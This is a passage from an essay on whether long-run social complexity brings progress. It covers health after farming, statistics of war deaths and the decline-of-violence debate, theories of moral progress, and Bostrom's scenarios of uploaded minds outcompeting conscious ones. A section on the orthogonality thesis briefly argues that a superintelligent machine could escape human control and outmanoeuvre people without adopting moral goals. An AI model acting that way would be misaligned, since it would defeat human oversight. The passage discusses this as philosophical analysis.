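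There are plausible reasons for a decline. A family that lives on maize has a much narrower diet than one that hunts deer and gathers nuts. People in a permanent village also live close to their own waste, and diseases spread more easily in a crowd. Larger harvests weren't shared equally. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* reports that in most societies wealth became more unequal as people relied more on producing food.

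The bones are difficult to interpret, though. In 1992 the anthropologist James Wood and his colleagues described the "osteological paradox", in which a healthier population can leave skeletons with more signs of disease. If an infection kills the children in one village within a week, it leaves no marks on their bones, but children in another village who are strong enough to survive the same infection for years will have scarred bones. Estimates of life expectancy from cemeteries have a similar problem. Early farmers probably had more children than foragers did, and a village with more births buries more infants, so the average age at death in its cemetery falls even if each child's chances of survival are the same as before. This may explain part of the drop from 26 years to 19 at Dickson Mounds.

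In 2022 the anthropologist Stephanie Marciniak and her colleagues used ancient DNA to compare the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights their genes predicted. Early farmers were on average 3.8 centimetres shorter than expected relative to the foragers who came before them. Later generations gradually made up the difference. But when the researchers also accounted for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 centimetres and could have been due to chance. So height probably did decline in Europe, but not permanently.

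There is no sign that health improved steadily as societies became more complex, whether farming made it worse or merely failed to improve it. Roughly half of all children died before adulthood among the foragers whom anthropologists have studied, and about the same proportion died in farming and urban societies before modern medicine. The economist Thomas Malthus offered a reason in 1798. If a new crop doubles the harvest in a valley, more children survive, and the population grows until each family has no more food than before. At a growth rate of 0.5% a year, a population doubles in about 140 years, so even a big improvement in farming would raise living standards for only a few generations. After about 1800, production and medical knowledge grew faster than the population, and families later chose to have fewer children.

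For about 98% of the time since people began to farm, step 1 of the progress argument held, but there is no clear evidence that step 2 did. A defender of the argument could reply that the population grew from a few million to about a billion by 1800, so if those people's lives were worth living, total welfare grew enormously even though the average didn't. But many people would not count a larger number of hungry families as progress.

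The earlier growth in complexity may have made the modern gains possible, since vaccines and sewers needed universities, printers and governments that could raise taxes. But vaccines and sewers have worked for only two centuries, so a forecaster who extends the rise in welfare into the future is relying on one recent episode rather than ten thousand years of evidence.

### Pinker's case

The best-known argument that violence has declined is Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). At the prehistoric sites he listed, violence had killed about 15% of the people on average. He put the figure for the twentieth-century world at about 3%, even counting genocides and man-made famines. In western Europe, the murder rate fell from tens per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to about one. The great powers fought one another for centuries but have not done so since the Korean War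 ended in 1953.

Pinker attributes the decline in violence partly to governments that stop people from taking revenge themselves, and partly to trade, which makes other people worth more alive than dead. He also credits literacy and reasoning, which help people see things from a stranger's point of view. He does not promise that the decline will continue.

The murder figures are the most convincing evidence. A national murder rate adds up hundreds or thousands of separate killings, so no single one can change it much, and the rate has fallen in many countries. The prehistoric figures are weaker, because Pinker's list favoured sites with unusually many violent deaths, as the anthropologist Brian Ferguson objected in 2013. Complex societies also don't seem to have been more merciful in war. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* (Basava,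 2025) compared 73 societies and found little or no link in either direction between complexity and indiscriminate killing.

Whether wars have become less deadly depends a lot on whether one counts total deaths or deaths as a share of the world's population. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) uses a middle estimate of about 13 million deaths for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, when the world had about 240 million people. The Second World War killed about 73 million people out of 2.3 billion. That is more than five times as many deaths, but the rebellion killed 5.4% of the world's people and the war 3.2%. Estimates for the rebellion range from 8 to 36 million deaths, because some of the people missing from later Chinese tax records may have been alive but uncounted.

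Deaths per person is the right measure of how likely a person is to die in a war. But it can fall because the population has grown, even if wars are as frequent and as large as ever. A similar problem arises when researchers divide the number of wars by the number of pairs of countries that could fight. Fifty countries form 1,225 pairs and 190 form 17,955, so with the same number of wars, the rate per pair would fall by 93%.

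### Why a quiet seventy years proves so little

War deaths have what statisticians call a heavy tail, which means that a few events are so large that they make up most of the total. Human height isn't like this. If a teacher measures thirty pupils, no new pupil will be tall enough to double the average. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, fitted a curve called a power law to wars between states that killed at least 7,061 people in battle. The probability of a war with *x* deaths is proportional to

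x^(−1.53).

The share of wars with more than *x* deaths therefore falls in proportion to x^(−0.53), so a war ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare. Out of 100 wars that each kill at least 10,000 people, we would expect about 30 to kill at least 100,000, nine to kill at least a million and three to kill at least ten million. Those three would together kill at least 30 million people, compared with fewer than 7 million for the 70 smallest wars.

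To see why a recent average can mislead, imagine a world in which each decade has a 95% chance of one million war deaths and a 5% chance of 100 million. The true average is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95 million deaths a decade.

The chance of seven quiet decades in a row is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. Most people who look back over seventy years in this world will therefore see an average of one million, a sixth of the true figure, and may well conclude that war is dying out. If the eighth decade is bad, the average rises to more than 13 million.

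If the danger really has fallen from 5% a decade to 1%, the chance of seven quiet decades would be 93% instead of 70%. Seeing them therefore favours the lower danger by only about 1.3 to 1, even though it is a fifth as large. The quiet decades are also no evidence that the danger has stayed the same, because they are likely either way.

People have concluded too soon in the past that war was declining. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, quotes the English historian Henry Buckle, who wrote in 1858 that war was steadily declining and pointed to nearly forty years of peace before the latest hostilities. The First World War began 56 years later.

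### The statistical critics

Cirillo and Taleb collected 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million came 93 years apart on average. If such conflicts occur at random at that rate, a sixty-year period has about a 52% chance of having none, so their absence in the sixty years before 2015 is weak evidence that war has become less common. Cirillo and Taleb also found no trend in the number of large wars over the past 500 years.

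They also argued that past averages understate the danger. With death tolls scaled to today's population, conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people killed about 18 million on average, but the curve that best fitted the data implied a true average of about 37 million. Part of the difference arises because the curve allows for wars larger than any in history, up to one that kills everyone alive. No conflict in the data killed more than 19% of the world's people, so the estimate depends on how far one trusts the curve beyond that point, although the general warning doesn't depend on the exact number.

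Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested whether chance could explain the relative peace since the Second World War. He used 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and counted the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. A large war began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. He then simulated many histories in which the distribution of war sizes never changed, by keeping the dates of the wars and drawing each war's size at random from the real ones. About 62% of these histories contained a 64-year stretch with no more large wars than there were from 1940 to 2003.

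That 62% is the chance of a quiet stretch somewhere in 181 years, and the chance for one particular stretch is lower. At the average rate for the whole period, we would expect eight or nine large wars in 64 years, and the chance of five or fewer is about 15%. So the peace is a little surprising if the rate didn't change, but it could easily be luck.

Clauset calculated that the pattern would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years before it stood out clearly from chance. The test is therefore too weak to rule out a moderate change, though it does rule out a dramatic one. If the rate of large wars did halve after 1945, nobody could confirm it this way until the next century. Clauset told Nautilus that a model with more information, such as who fought whom and why, might shorten the wait.

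Pinker, by contrast, calculated that at the rate of wars between great powers from 1495 to 1945, a 65-year stretch with a single such war had only a one in a thousand chance. The two results are compatible because Clauset counts every large war between states, including those between smaller countries such as Iran and Iraq. Clauset suggests that more frequent wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia may have offset a real decline in Europe. Nuclear weapons may explain why the great powers stopped fighting each other, in which case the same weapons would make any new war between them far worse.

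The political scientist Bear Braumoeller was more pessimistic. In *Only the Dead* (Braumoeller 2021, first published in 2019), he found that states started conflicts at a rising rate for nearly two centuries, and that the rate fell only after the Cold War. On his research page, *Trends in International Warfare*, he adds that extremely deadly wars are no less likely than they were in the 1930s. But he also found that the way countries organise their relations strongly affects how often conflicts start. If he is right, the fall after the Cold War was real but depended on arrangements that governments can abandon.

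### Studies that find a change

Other researchers looked for when the pattern of wars most likely changed. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used almost the same 95 wars as Clauset but modelled the full range of war sizes. They concluded that wars probably became less deadly around 1950. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, but that the earlier and later wars clearly differed. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, used methods designed for heavy-tailed data and also found changes. Their candidate dates include the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994, according to *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020).

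These results are good evidence that war has not followed one fixed pattern for two hundred years. They are less reassuring about the largest wars, because a method that uses wars of every size can fairly quickly detect that common wars have become smaller, even if the danger of another world war has stayed the same. And if the pattern could change around 1910, shortly before the First World War, a good change around 1950 could also reverse.

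### The figures for 2025

The most recent data show an increase in organised violence. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), the annual report from its conflict data programme, recorded 65 conflicts in 2025 that involved at least one state, the most since its records began in 1946. A record eight were between states, up from two in 2023. OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) reported that organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, up from about 187,000 in 2024. Deliberate attacks on civilians killed about 76,500 of them, more than five times as many as the year before, mainly because of massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher. Fighting between non-state groups, such as drug cartels, killed about 14,500, the fewest since 2013.

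Per person, 2025 was still far less deadly than the worst years of the twentieth century. Organised violence killed about 3 in every 100,000 people worldwide, whereas the Second World War killed more than 500 in every 100,000 a year. The number of conflicts is at a record high partly because there are many more countries than in 1946. But the rise in wars between states counts against the idea that countries have stopped settling disputes by force, and the war in Ukraine has already passed Clauset's threshold for a large war.

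One bad year can't establish a new trend any more than Buckle's forty good ones could. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, nearly two fifths of the world total. A ceasefire there could make the next year's figures look like a return to progress, and a wider war could make them many times worse, even if countries' general willingness to fight had not changed.

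## Has morality improved, and would it keep improving?

A decline in violence isn't enough to establish moral improvement, which on most views also requires people to recognise that others matter. War deaths can fall because governments fear nuclear weapons, even if no one disapproves of killing more than before. Beliefs, laws and conduct can also change independently, so a shopper may feel more sympathy for chickens than her grandmother did and still eat ten times as many.

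### Judging the past by the present

Anyone who measures past morality against present values risks arguing in a circle. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, points out that we got our values from the history we are judging, so it is trivial that values have moved towards ours. A hiker who wandered at random all day could look back and find that she had, on the whole, moved closer to wherever she ended up. If slaveholders had won every war, their descendants might now see the acceptance of slavery as moral progress.

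Judging moral change by today's values is circular, but we can partly avoid this by asking what the people affected thought at the time. Enslaved people ran away and rebelled long before abolition was respectable, so the case against slavery doesn't depend on modern values. We can also check a change against several moral views. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, might regret that families have become smaller. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that if American fertility had never dropped below four children per woman, the country would now have over a billion people. Few others would call smaller families a moral loss. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also list the growth of imprisonment and factory farming, which looks bad on many views.

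The end of legal slavery, the end of torture as a routine part of criminal trials, and the extension of the vote to women all pass both tests. Whether morality as a whole has improved depends on how we weigh those gains against the losses, and someone who gives animals a lot of weight could reasonably conclude that it has got worse.

### Concern that follows gain

In *The Evolution of God* (2009), Wright applied the theory of *Nonzero* to religion. He argued that Jews, Christians and Muslims became more tolerant of outsiders when they saw something to gain from them, and more belligerent when they saw them as rivals. In *Why We Think They Hate Us* (2009), an excerpt adapted for Cato Unbound, he traces this to the moral imagination, our ability to see things from other people's point of view. He thinks natural selection shaped it to expand for allies and contract for enemies. For example,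 if a friend complains about an arrogant colleague, we remember someone just like that and sympathise, but if a rival complains, we wonder why he whines so much.

In this theory, people's concern for others depends on whether they perceive a shared gain, and they can be wrong about whether one exists. Wright thought most Muslims and most Westerners had interests in common. But the Muslims Americans saw on television were mostly ones who burned flags or supported terrorism, and Americans lost sympathy for other Muslims too.

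The philosopher Richard Joyce replied in the same exchange, which Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* collects. He imagines two strangers meeting on a mountain path, one short of food and the other short of water. They could swap, but one could also hit the other on the head and take everything. Suppose the swap is worth 3 to the first traveller, a successful robbery is worth 8 and a failed one costs him 10. If the stranger would fight him off with probability *p*, robbery is worth

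8(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 8 − 18*p*

on average, which is more than 3 whenever *p* is below about 28%. A traveller who cares only about himself will therefore trade with his equals and rob the weak. Joyce found it troubling to base tolerance on self-interest, because the same reasoning would recommend crushing the other side if circumstances changed.

Wright answered that he was using self-interest to persuade Americans to be tolerant, and that his moral reason for tolerance was that it would increase overall welfare if both sides practised it. This answers the moral objection well, but it doesn't help with a forecast. If people widen their concern because they expect to gain, we should expect them to narrow it when the gain disappears, whatever the best justification for tolerance is.

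Joyce also doubted that people have an evolved mechanism for recognising shared gains in general. Basket weaving was useful to our ancestors too, but nobody thinks the brain has a mechanism for it. Wright pointed to research on returned favours and on chimpanzees, which treat allies and rivals differently. In Cato Unbound's *On Just So Stories*, Joyce answered that people might have a mechanism for trade but none for other shared gains, just as a monkey might fear leopards but not lions. If so, people who readily spot trading partners may still be slow to sympathise with foreigners who share only a danger with them, such as a warming climate.

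Believing that everyone can gain doesn't always make people kind. The historian Jonathan Sheehan recalled in the exchange that Augustine supported the Roman suppression of the Donatists, a Christian sect, because he thought it would save their souls and so benefit everyone.

### Reason, or safety and plenty?

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer gave reason a larger role in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He argued that evolution gave people concern for relatives and for those who return favours, and that reasoning extends this concern to others. A man who wants to justify himself to his neighbours can't just say that his interests count for more because they are his. Once he accepts that a neighbour's interests matter as much as his own, it is hard to explain why the interests of people across the river matter less. The weakness of this account is that he may have no answer to the argument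 and still not change how he behaves.

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), emphasise the conditions people live in. In prehistory, outsiders could bring disease, violence or competition for food, but also trade and mates. Buchanan and Powell think our moral psychology evolved to respond to signs of either, so that people who perceive a threat keep their concern for their own group, while people who live in safety and plenty extend it more widely. Their theory fits the way wars stir up hatred of foreigners. But Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, objects that the theory can't explain the better treatment of women. Men oppressed women because women had less power, not because they thought women carried disease or were about to attack, and much of the improvement came when women fought for it.

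The three explanations make different predictions about a world in which people no longer need one another.

| Explanation | What widens concern | If people stop needing one another |
|---|---|---|
| **Interest (Wright)** | Seeing that both sides can gain | Concern shrinks for those with nothing to offer |
| **Reason (Singer)** | Having to justify oneself impartially | Concern can keep widening if people still act on good arguments |
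| **Conditions (Buchanan and Powell)** | Safety and plenty | Concern lasts while people feel safe, and shrinks if others begin to look like a threat |

Advanced AI could test these predictions if it made human labour worthless. Something similar may already have happened when people took up farming. Cofnas argues that early human groups had a dominant male, as chimpanzee groups do, until hunter-gatherers overthrew these males a couple of hundred thousand years ago and began to treat one another (at least the adult men) as equals. Farming then brought back steep hierarchies, because peasants couldn't easily defeat an army the way a few dozen people could gang up on a bully. On this view, the modern spread of equality partly restores what people had lost. Cofnas admits that the evidence about such a distant past is uncertain. But if he is right, a new technology once reversed a moral gain for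 thousands of years by making rulers harder to resist.

### Could slavery have lasted?

If the abolition of slavery was almost inevitable, whatever caused it might also correct the wrongs that remain. Drawing on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown's work on the British abolitionists, MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that history could easily have gone another way, and slavery might have stayed legal for much longer.

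Slavery is now illegal in every country, but as the Forethought essay notes, many countries gave up slavery or the slave trade under pressure from Britain. Worldwide abolition is therefore much weaker evidence that abolition was inevitable than it would be if each country had acted independently. Abolition was also reversible. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union forced millions of people to work in the twentieth century, and both were industrial states, which counts against the theory that industry makes forced labour obsolete.

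The philosopher Michael Huemer gives the best case on the other side in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (Huemer, 2016). He argues that it would be a strange coincidence if dozens of countries had each abolished slavery for an unrelated local reason. Abraham Lincoln, for example, freed most American slaves partly to help win the Civil War, but that explains abolition in only one country. Huemer also points out that people turned against torture and conquest, and in favour of democracy and votes for women, over roughly the same centuries. An explanation that applies only to slavery doesn't account for these other changes.

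Britain's influence explains some of the coincidence, but not all of it. In Haiti, enslaved rebels won their freedom in the 1790s, and enslaved people everywhere had the same reason to want it. The pressure against slavery was therefore widespread, but whether and when it succeeded depended on who had power. Even if abolition was inevitable, a hundred-year delay would have kept several more generations in slavery.

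### Seventy billion animals

Factory farming did not exist in 1900. By 2025, according to the Forethought essay, factory farms slaughtered more than 70 billion land animals a year, or about nine for every person on Earth. People kill about 200 million chickens a day. If chickens feel pain and fear, as they seem to, factory farming is an enormous moral failure in a period that people usually credit with moral progress.

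A farmer doesn't have to be cruel to keep his chickens in bad conditions. Suppose his shed can hold 10,000 chickens with room to move, or 20,000 if he crowds them. He earns $1 on each bird in the roomy shed and 70 cents on each in the crowded one, because more of them fall ill. Crowding still earns him $14,000 instead of $10,000. He loses a little when a chicken suffers, so their interests aren't completely opposed, but the chickens gain almost nothing from this. Unlike workers, they can't strike or leave, and a farmer who gave them more room out of kindness might lose his customers to a cheaper rival.

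Wright's explanation fits this case well, because people have little to gain from treating chickens better. Buchanan and Powell can point out that concern for animals has grown in many countries, even though animals can't campaign for themselves. But the prosperity that makes people more sympathetic also lets them buy more meat, so a wider moral circle doesn't guarantee less harm. If better laws halved each animal's suffering while the number of animals rose tenfold, total suffering would still rise fivefold.

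MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that the same could happen to digital minds (computer programs that have experiences, if they are possible). Their makers could design them to enjoy a kind of servitude that might still be bad, and never to complain about it. This would remove the pressure of protest, which helped to end many past injustices.

### Huemer's argument from convergence

Huemer uses the history of reform to argue for moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. He says values around the world have become more liberal. By "liberal" he means recognising people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of the individual, and opposing needless violence and coercion. He thinks this change happened because liberalism is correct and people have gradually discovered that it is.

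He compares morality with science. The Iroquois believed that a muskrat made the continents by piling mud on a turtle's back, and other peoples had other stories, but geologists everywhere now accept plate tectonics. If people can discover moral truths, we would expect early disagreement and later convergence there too. Moral views also changed much too fast for genetic evolution to explain. The United States, for example, ended its segregation laws in the 1960s.

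Huemer explains how fallible people could make such discoveries. In any society, some people are a little less biased than the rest and notice some of its errors. They rarely see far beyond their own culture, but they tend to argue well and often have influential jobs. They therefore shift opinion slightly, and the next generation starts from there. For example, John Locke argued in 1689 for tolerating other religions but refused to tolerate atheists. Once people had accepted tolerating other religions, later reformers could more easily defend atheists.

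Cofnas replies that self-interest can explain the same trend without any moral truth. Most people have never wanted a master to beat them, a king to tax them without their consent or an army to burn their village. When they gain power they demand better treatment, and this one motive produces reforms on many issues, so there is no coincidence to explain. As violence declines, people also become more sensitive to it and sympathise more easily with strangers. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, also thinks the evidence fits better if there are no such truths, and attributes part of the convergence to conformity within an increasingly global culture.

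The pattern of progress seems to favour Cofnas. Reform has gone furthest for groups that could organise, while chickens, which can't organise, are worse off than ever. Huemer can reply that many British abolitionists had nothing to gain from ending slavery. Cofnas would attribute their support for abolition to empathy, which he thinks natural selection gave us for reasons unrelated to moral truth. But we also evolved the ability to count, and we can still use it to discover truths about numbers. So self-interest and empathy can explain the convergence, which makes it weaker evidence for realism but doesn't show that realism is false.

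### Would a more capable mind be a better one?

If people found moral truths by reasoning, a mind that reasons much better might find more of them. Huemer's argument doesn't extend to such a mind, though, because one of its steps is that human beings tend to abolish practices they generally regard as seriously unjust. A different kind of mind might see that a practice is unjust and carry on with it.

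The main reason to expect this is what Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. *General purpose intelligence*, an essay in defence of the thesis, compares it to David Hume's view that reason and morality are independent. A chess program, for example, searches through possible moves, scores the positions they lead to and picks the move with the best score. If a programmer reverses the scores, the program will use the same skill to lose as fast as it can. This shows how skill at reaching a goal can be separate from the choice of goal, though it doesn't prove the thesis for minds that can think about anything.

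In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reconstruct the case that superintelligence could threaten human existence, and argue that it uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that could escape human control would presumably have general intelligence, including the ability to think about its own goals. But the orthogonality thesis is most plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has. Häggström (2021) answers that the case for danger still works if we mean instrumental intelligence throughout. This seems right, since a machine that was good enough at achieving its goals could outmanoeuvre us without ever asking whether they were worth achieving. Even if it did ask, it might not change them, just as a father may still care more about his own child than about a stranger's after finding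 no good argument for doing so.

Realists have a stronger reply. A machine able to take over the world would surely know a lot of mathematics, and mathematical truths don't affect the physical world any more than moral truths do. If the machine can discover mathematical truths, it is odd to assume that it can't discover moral ones. Some realists also accept internalism, the view that sincerely believing something is wrong gives you at least some motivation to avoid it. If internalism is true, a superintelligence that understood morality would have some motivation to act on it.

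Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that this misunderstands what internalism implies. Someone can be motivated to do what is right but have a much stronger motivation to do something else, as when people break a promise and feel bad about it. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if moral knowledge motivates people, they may avoid acquiring it, much as they avoid lectures on how much they should give to charity. The realist's reply therefore gives us some reason to expect a very capable mind to know what is right, but less reason to expect it to act on that knowledge.

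### Would future societies agree on what is good?

The Forethought essay doubts that present agreement or past progress gives us much reason to expect people with advanced technology to converge on the right values and act on them. Nearly everyone now values health and wealth, but one reason is that these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both support a new hospital. Their disagreement could matter much more once technology can reshape minds. The first might want to fill the world with beings in constant bliss who hardly want anything, and the second might find that a terrible waste.

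Past moral progress doesn't establish that morality will keep improving. Perhaps liberal values spread because they suited industrial economies, or because countries that traded with one another found it easier to share a moral outlook. If so, we have no particular reason to expect those values to spread further once machines do the work.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give an argument that doesn't depend on whether moral realism is true. If realism is true, the correct morality may be so strange that most people wouldn't want to follow it, even with a superintelligent adviser to explain it. If realism is false, people who start from different values have no common truth to converge on. The argument relies on their claim that only a narrow range of futures would come close to the best possible one, so even small moral disagreements can lose much of the possible value. Someone who thinks that many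 futures would be nearly as good as the best should worry much less.

Greater wealth might lead people to give more to others, because they run out of things to buy for themselves. But billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of the $800 billion that their wealth of about $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return. Some selfish desires also have no limit, such as wanting more galaxies than a rival has.

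MacAskill used to put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be, and he now puts it at 5 to 10%. These figures are personal judgements. They don't mean that life will probably be miserable, since a pleasant world could still fall far short of the best one. The series mostly leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, but Moorhouse says in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that this isn't because he and MacAskill think they are very unlikely or worth ignoring.

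They put more hope in trade between people with different values. If most people want an ordinary pleasant life and a few want to create as much happiness as possible, the majority could keep the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the few. Such trades can also help those who have nothing to offer. Someone who cares about chickens could pay a shop to sell meat alternatives more cheaply. The shop, its customers and the chickens would all be better off, though the chickens would gain only because someone who cares about them has money to spend.

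## Could evolution continue while everything valuable disappears?

The trades that MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for can help beings with nothing to offer only while someone who cares about them has money to spend, and competition might gradually take that money away. This is the core of Bostrom's second objection to the Panglossian view. The objection challenges step 4 of the progress argument, the claim that the cause of past improvement will still operate under future technology.

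Bostrom argues that even if life and society keep becoming more complex and no sudden disaster such as nuclear war occurs, consciousness and everything people enjoy could disappear, because they might stop helping anyone to compete. He describes two ways this could happen. He thinks we have no strong reason to rule them out, though he doesn't say that either is likely.

### Copying a mind

Bostrom's scenarios involve mind uploading, which nobody can do yet. Technicians would freeze a brain, cut it into slices and scan them. Software would use the scans to map every neuron and the strength of every connection, and a powerful computer would simulate how the neurons affect one another. If this worked, the simulation would have the person's memories and habits of thought.

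Bostrom thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, so a world of conscious uploads could be very good. Anyone who thinks only living brains can be conscious should worry more than he does, because on that view the uploads would feel nothing from the start.

### The Mindless Outsourcers

Suppose an uploaded mind called Ruth runs an accounting business. A specialist firm sells arithmetic more cheaply than she can do it, so she switches off that part of her mind to save computing time. Later she hires a language module to write to her clients, and then an executive module that reads her goals and manages her affairs. Each change makes the business more profitable, but eventually Ruth no longer exists, even though the business is still running.

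A competitor who keeps her whole mind is like someone who knits her own jumpers instead of buying them. She may enjoy it, but it takes more resources than her neighbours use, so she can make fewer copies of herself. After many rounds of copying, minds like hers are very rare.

This world could contain vast colonies of modules, far more complex than anything that exists now. But complexity doesn't guarantee that anyone is there to benefit. We don't think a company has feelings beyond those of the people in it, and we close companies that no longer serve anyone. Bostrom imagines a very rich economy made up entirely of such structures, with no conscious employees or customers.

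One reason for hope is that modules might work best in bundles about as large as a human mind. An arithmetic module may have to fit a particular language module, and both may have to fit the module that makes decisions. Economists similarly argue that firms exist because employing an accountant is often cheaper than finding and briefing a new one for each job. Bostrom accepts that this could happen but sees no compelling reason to expect it. Human minds may be the best design only for brains that can't exchange parts. Nobody knows which features of a mind produce consciousness, so even if bundles survived, they might not be conscious.

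### All work and no fun

In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers are still conscious but have stopped doing anything for its own sake. Of two uploads who never need sleep, one might work sixteen hours a day and spend eight with friends, while the other works all twenty-four. If they earn the same hourly rate and spend all their earnings on copying themselves, the second type multiplies one and a half times as fast. By the time the sociable type has doubled ten times, the other has doubled fifteen times and outnumbers it by 32 to 1.

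The winners might spend their whole lives on "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure", as Bostrom puts it. Humour, love, sport and parenthood were useful to our ancestors, but that doesn't show they will be useful to an upload. Both of Bostrom's worlds would score very high on Turchin's measure of social complexity, so step 1 of the progress argument would still hold after step 2 had failed.

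### Why the present is unusual

A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as they let him. Hardly anyone does this, and couples in rich countries usually have fewer children than they could support. Our desires evolved when sex led to children more reliably than it does now, so they no longer maximise the number of our descendants. Bostrom calls this mismatch an evolutionary disequilibrium.

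Bostrom expects that if technology stood still for long enough, people would evolve a stronger wish for children or a dislike of contraception. Culture could produce the same result sooner. The Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control, had about nine children per woman, according to research from the 1950s that he cites.

Since about 1800, output has been able to grow faster than the population, partly because people want a limited number of children and partly because biology limits how fast they can have them. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes about fifteen years to mature. Uploads and AI systems could copy themselves almost instantly, and the copies would already be mature. Selection would also favour those that most wanted to copy themselves.

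Bostrom suggests that the number of uploads could double in days. Even a much slower pace would be a problem. Suppose the number doubles every month, while output doubles every year, which is far faster than the world economy has ever grown. After *t* years, income per head as a fraction of its starting level is

2^*t* / 2^(12*t*) = 2^(−11*t*).

After one year there would be 4,096 times as many uploads sharing twice as much output, so income per head would fall to 1/2,048 of its starting level, turning $40,000 into less than $20. Long before then, most uploads could no longer pay for the computers they run on, so copying would slow to the rate of economic growth, with average income close to subsistence. A government that promised every upload a minimum income would go bankrupt. Colonising space wouldn't help for long either, because even an empire expanding at the speed of light would gain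 resources much more slowly than a population that keeps doubling.

This calculation overstates how fast income would fall, because the copies would also work. If output also rose in proportion to the number of workers to the power of 0.7, a typical assumption when the amount of machinery is fixed, income would fall to about a sixth of its starting level in the first year and a thirty-seventh by the end of the second. But it would still fall, unless something limited the copying or output grew as fast as the population.

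### Would play and art survive as signals?

The disequilibrium doesn't explain why people dance and tell jokes, since they did both long before contraception. One explanation is that such behaviour is a hard-to-fake signal. Only a healthy peacock can grow and carry a huge tail, so peahens benefit from choosing a mate with one. Perhaps future minds would keep music and wit for the same reason, to show others how capable they are.

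Bostrom thinks we shouldn't count on elaborate display to preserve what we value. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads could reproduce without mates. They might also have simpler ways to prove their abilities. Banks already rely more on a loan applicant's accounts than on his Rolex, and an upload might let an auditor inspect its mind. Elaborate displays also aren't always worth having. Kwakiutl chiefs in the Pacific Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth in public, and future minds might show off in equally pointless ways.

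### Losing everything, or only a share

Bostrom calls agents eudaemonic if they keep consciousness and activities that are valuable for their own sake. They could lose to more efficient competitors the way species usually do, by running out of resources and dying out. They could also lose while surviving and even prospering, if their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing.

These outcomes can be very different for the agents themselves. Suppose eudaemonic agents own half the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 2% a year while their competitors' grows by 3%. After a thousand years of uninterrupted growth, the eudaemonic agents would be about 400 million times richer but would own only about one part in 17,000 of the total. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because their competitors would have used up resources that could have supported far more good lives. Someone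 who cares mainly that good lives continue might be quite satisfied.

He also rejects the idea that the winners deserve the world because they are fitter. If a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but nobody would think their fitness made the outcome good.

### Changing what competition rewards

Eudaemonic agents might not be able to stop dangerous competitors from arising. Error-correcting codes, which detect and repair mistakes in stored data, could make copying almost perfectly reliable, but minds also change through learning, and new combinations of modules might behave in ways nobody predicted. Only a completely static society could prevent all such changes. Besides, some people alive today would happily give up leisure to have more copies of themselves, and Bostrom sees no ethical way to remove them.

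Bostrom therefore proposes changing the fitness function, the conditions that determine which types of agent or organisation spread and which decline. Suppose an outsourcer like Ruth produces 110 units a year and a whole mind produces 100. If there are equal numbers of each, a government can take 5 units from every outsourcer and give 5 to every whole mind. Both then have 105, so they can make the same number of copies of themselves. Bostrom prefers taxes to a ban because outsourcing is useful for some tasks. He would also allow harmless agents without feelings, since they can still make things for people.

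People who value conscious life could, in theory, pay to preserve it without any government. Bostrom doubts that this would be enough. More productive competitors might rob them or lobby for laws that take their wealth. The values of the eudaemonic agents might also drift over the generations. And even if a million people were each willing to give $10 to keep conscious minds in existence, they may not contribute, because each person's $10 makes almost no difference.

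If a neighbouring country doesn't adopt the tax, outsourcers there keep all 110 units and outgrow everyone who pays it. A country that expects this may drop its own tax before it has lost anything. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, able to solve its own coordination problems. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine or even a shared moral code that includes some means of enforcement.

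Bostrom cites Wright's *Nonzero* as a persuasive case that political integration has grown over the long run, and says that a singleton would be the logical end of this trend if it continued. This fits a little awkwardly with his warning, just before, against projecting good trends into the future, but his claim is conditional and he doesn't treat the trend as evidence that things will go well. He presents political integration as something people might use to escape a bad outcome.

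### Does a good goal slow anyone down?

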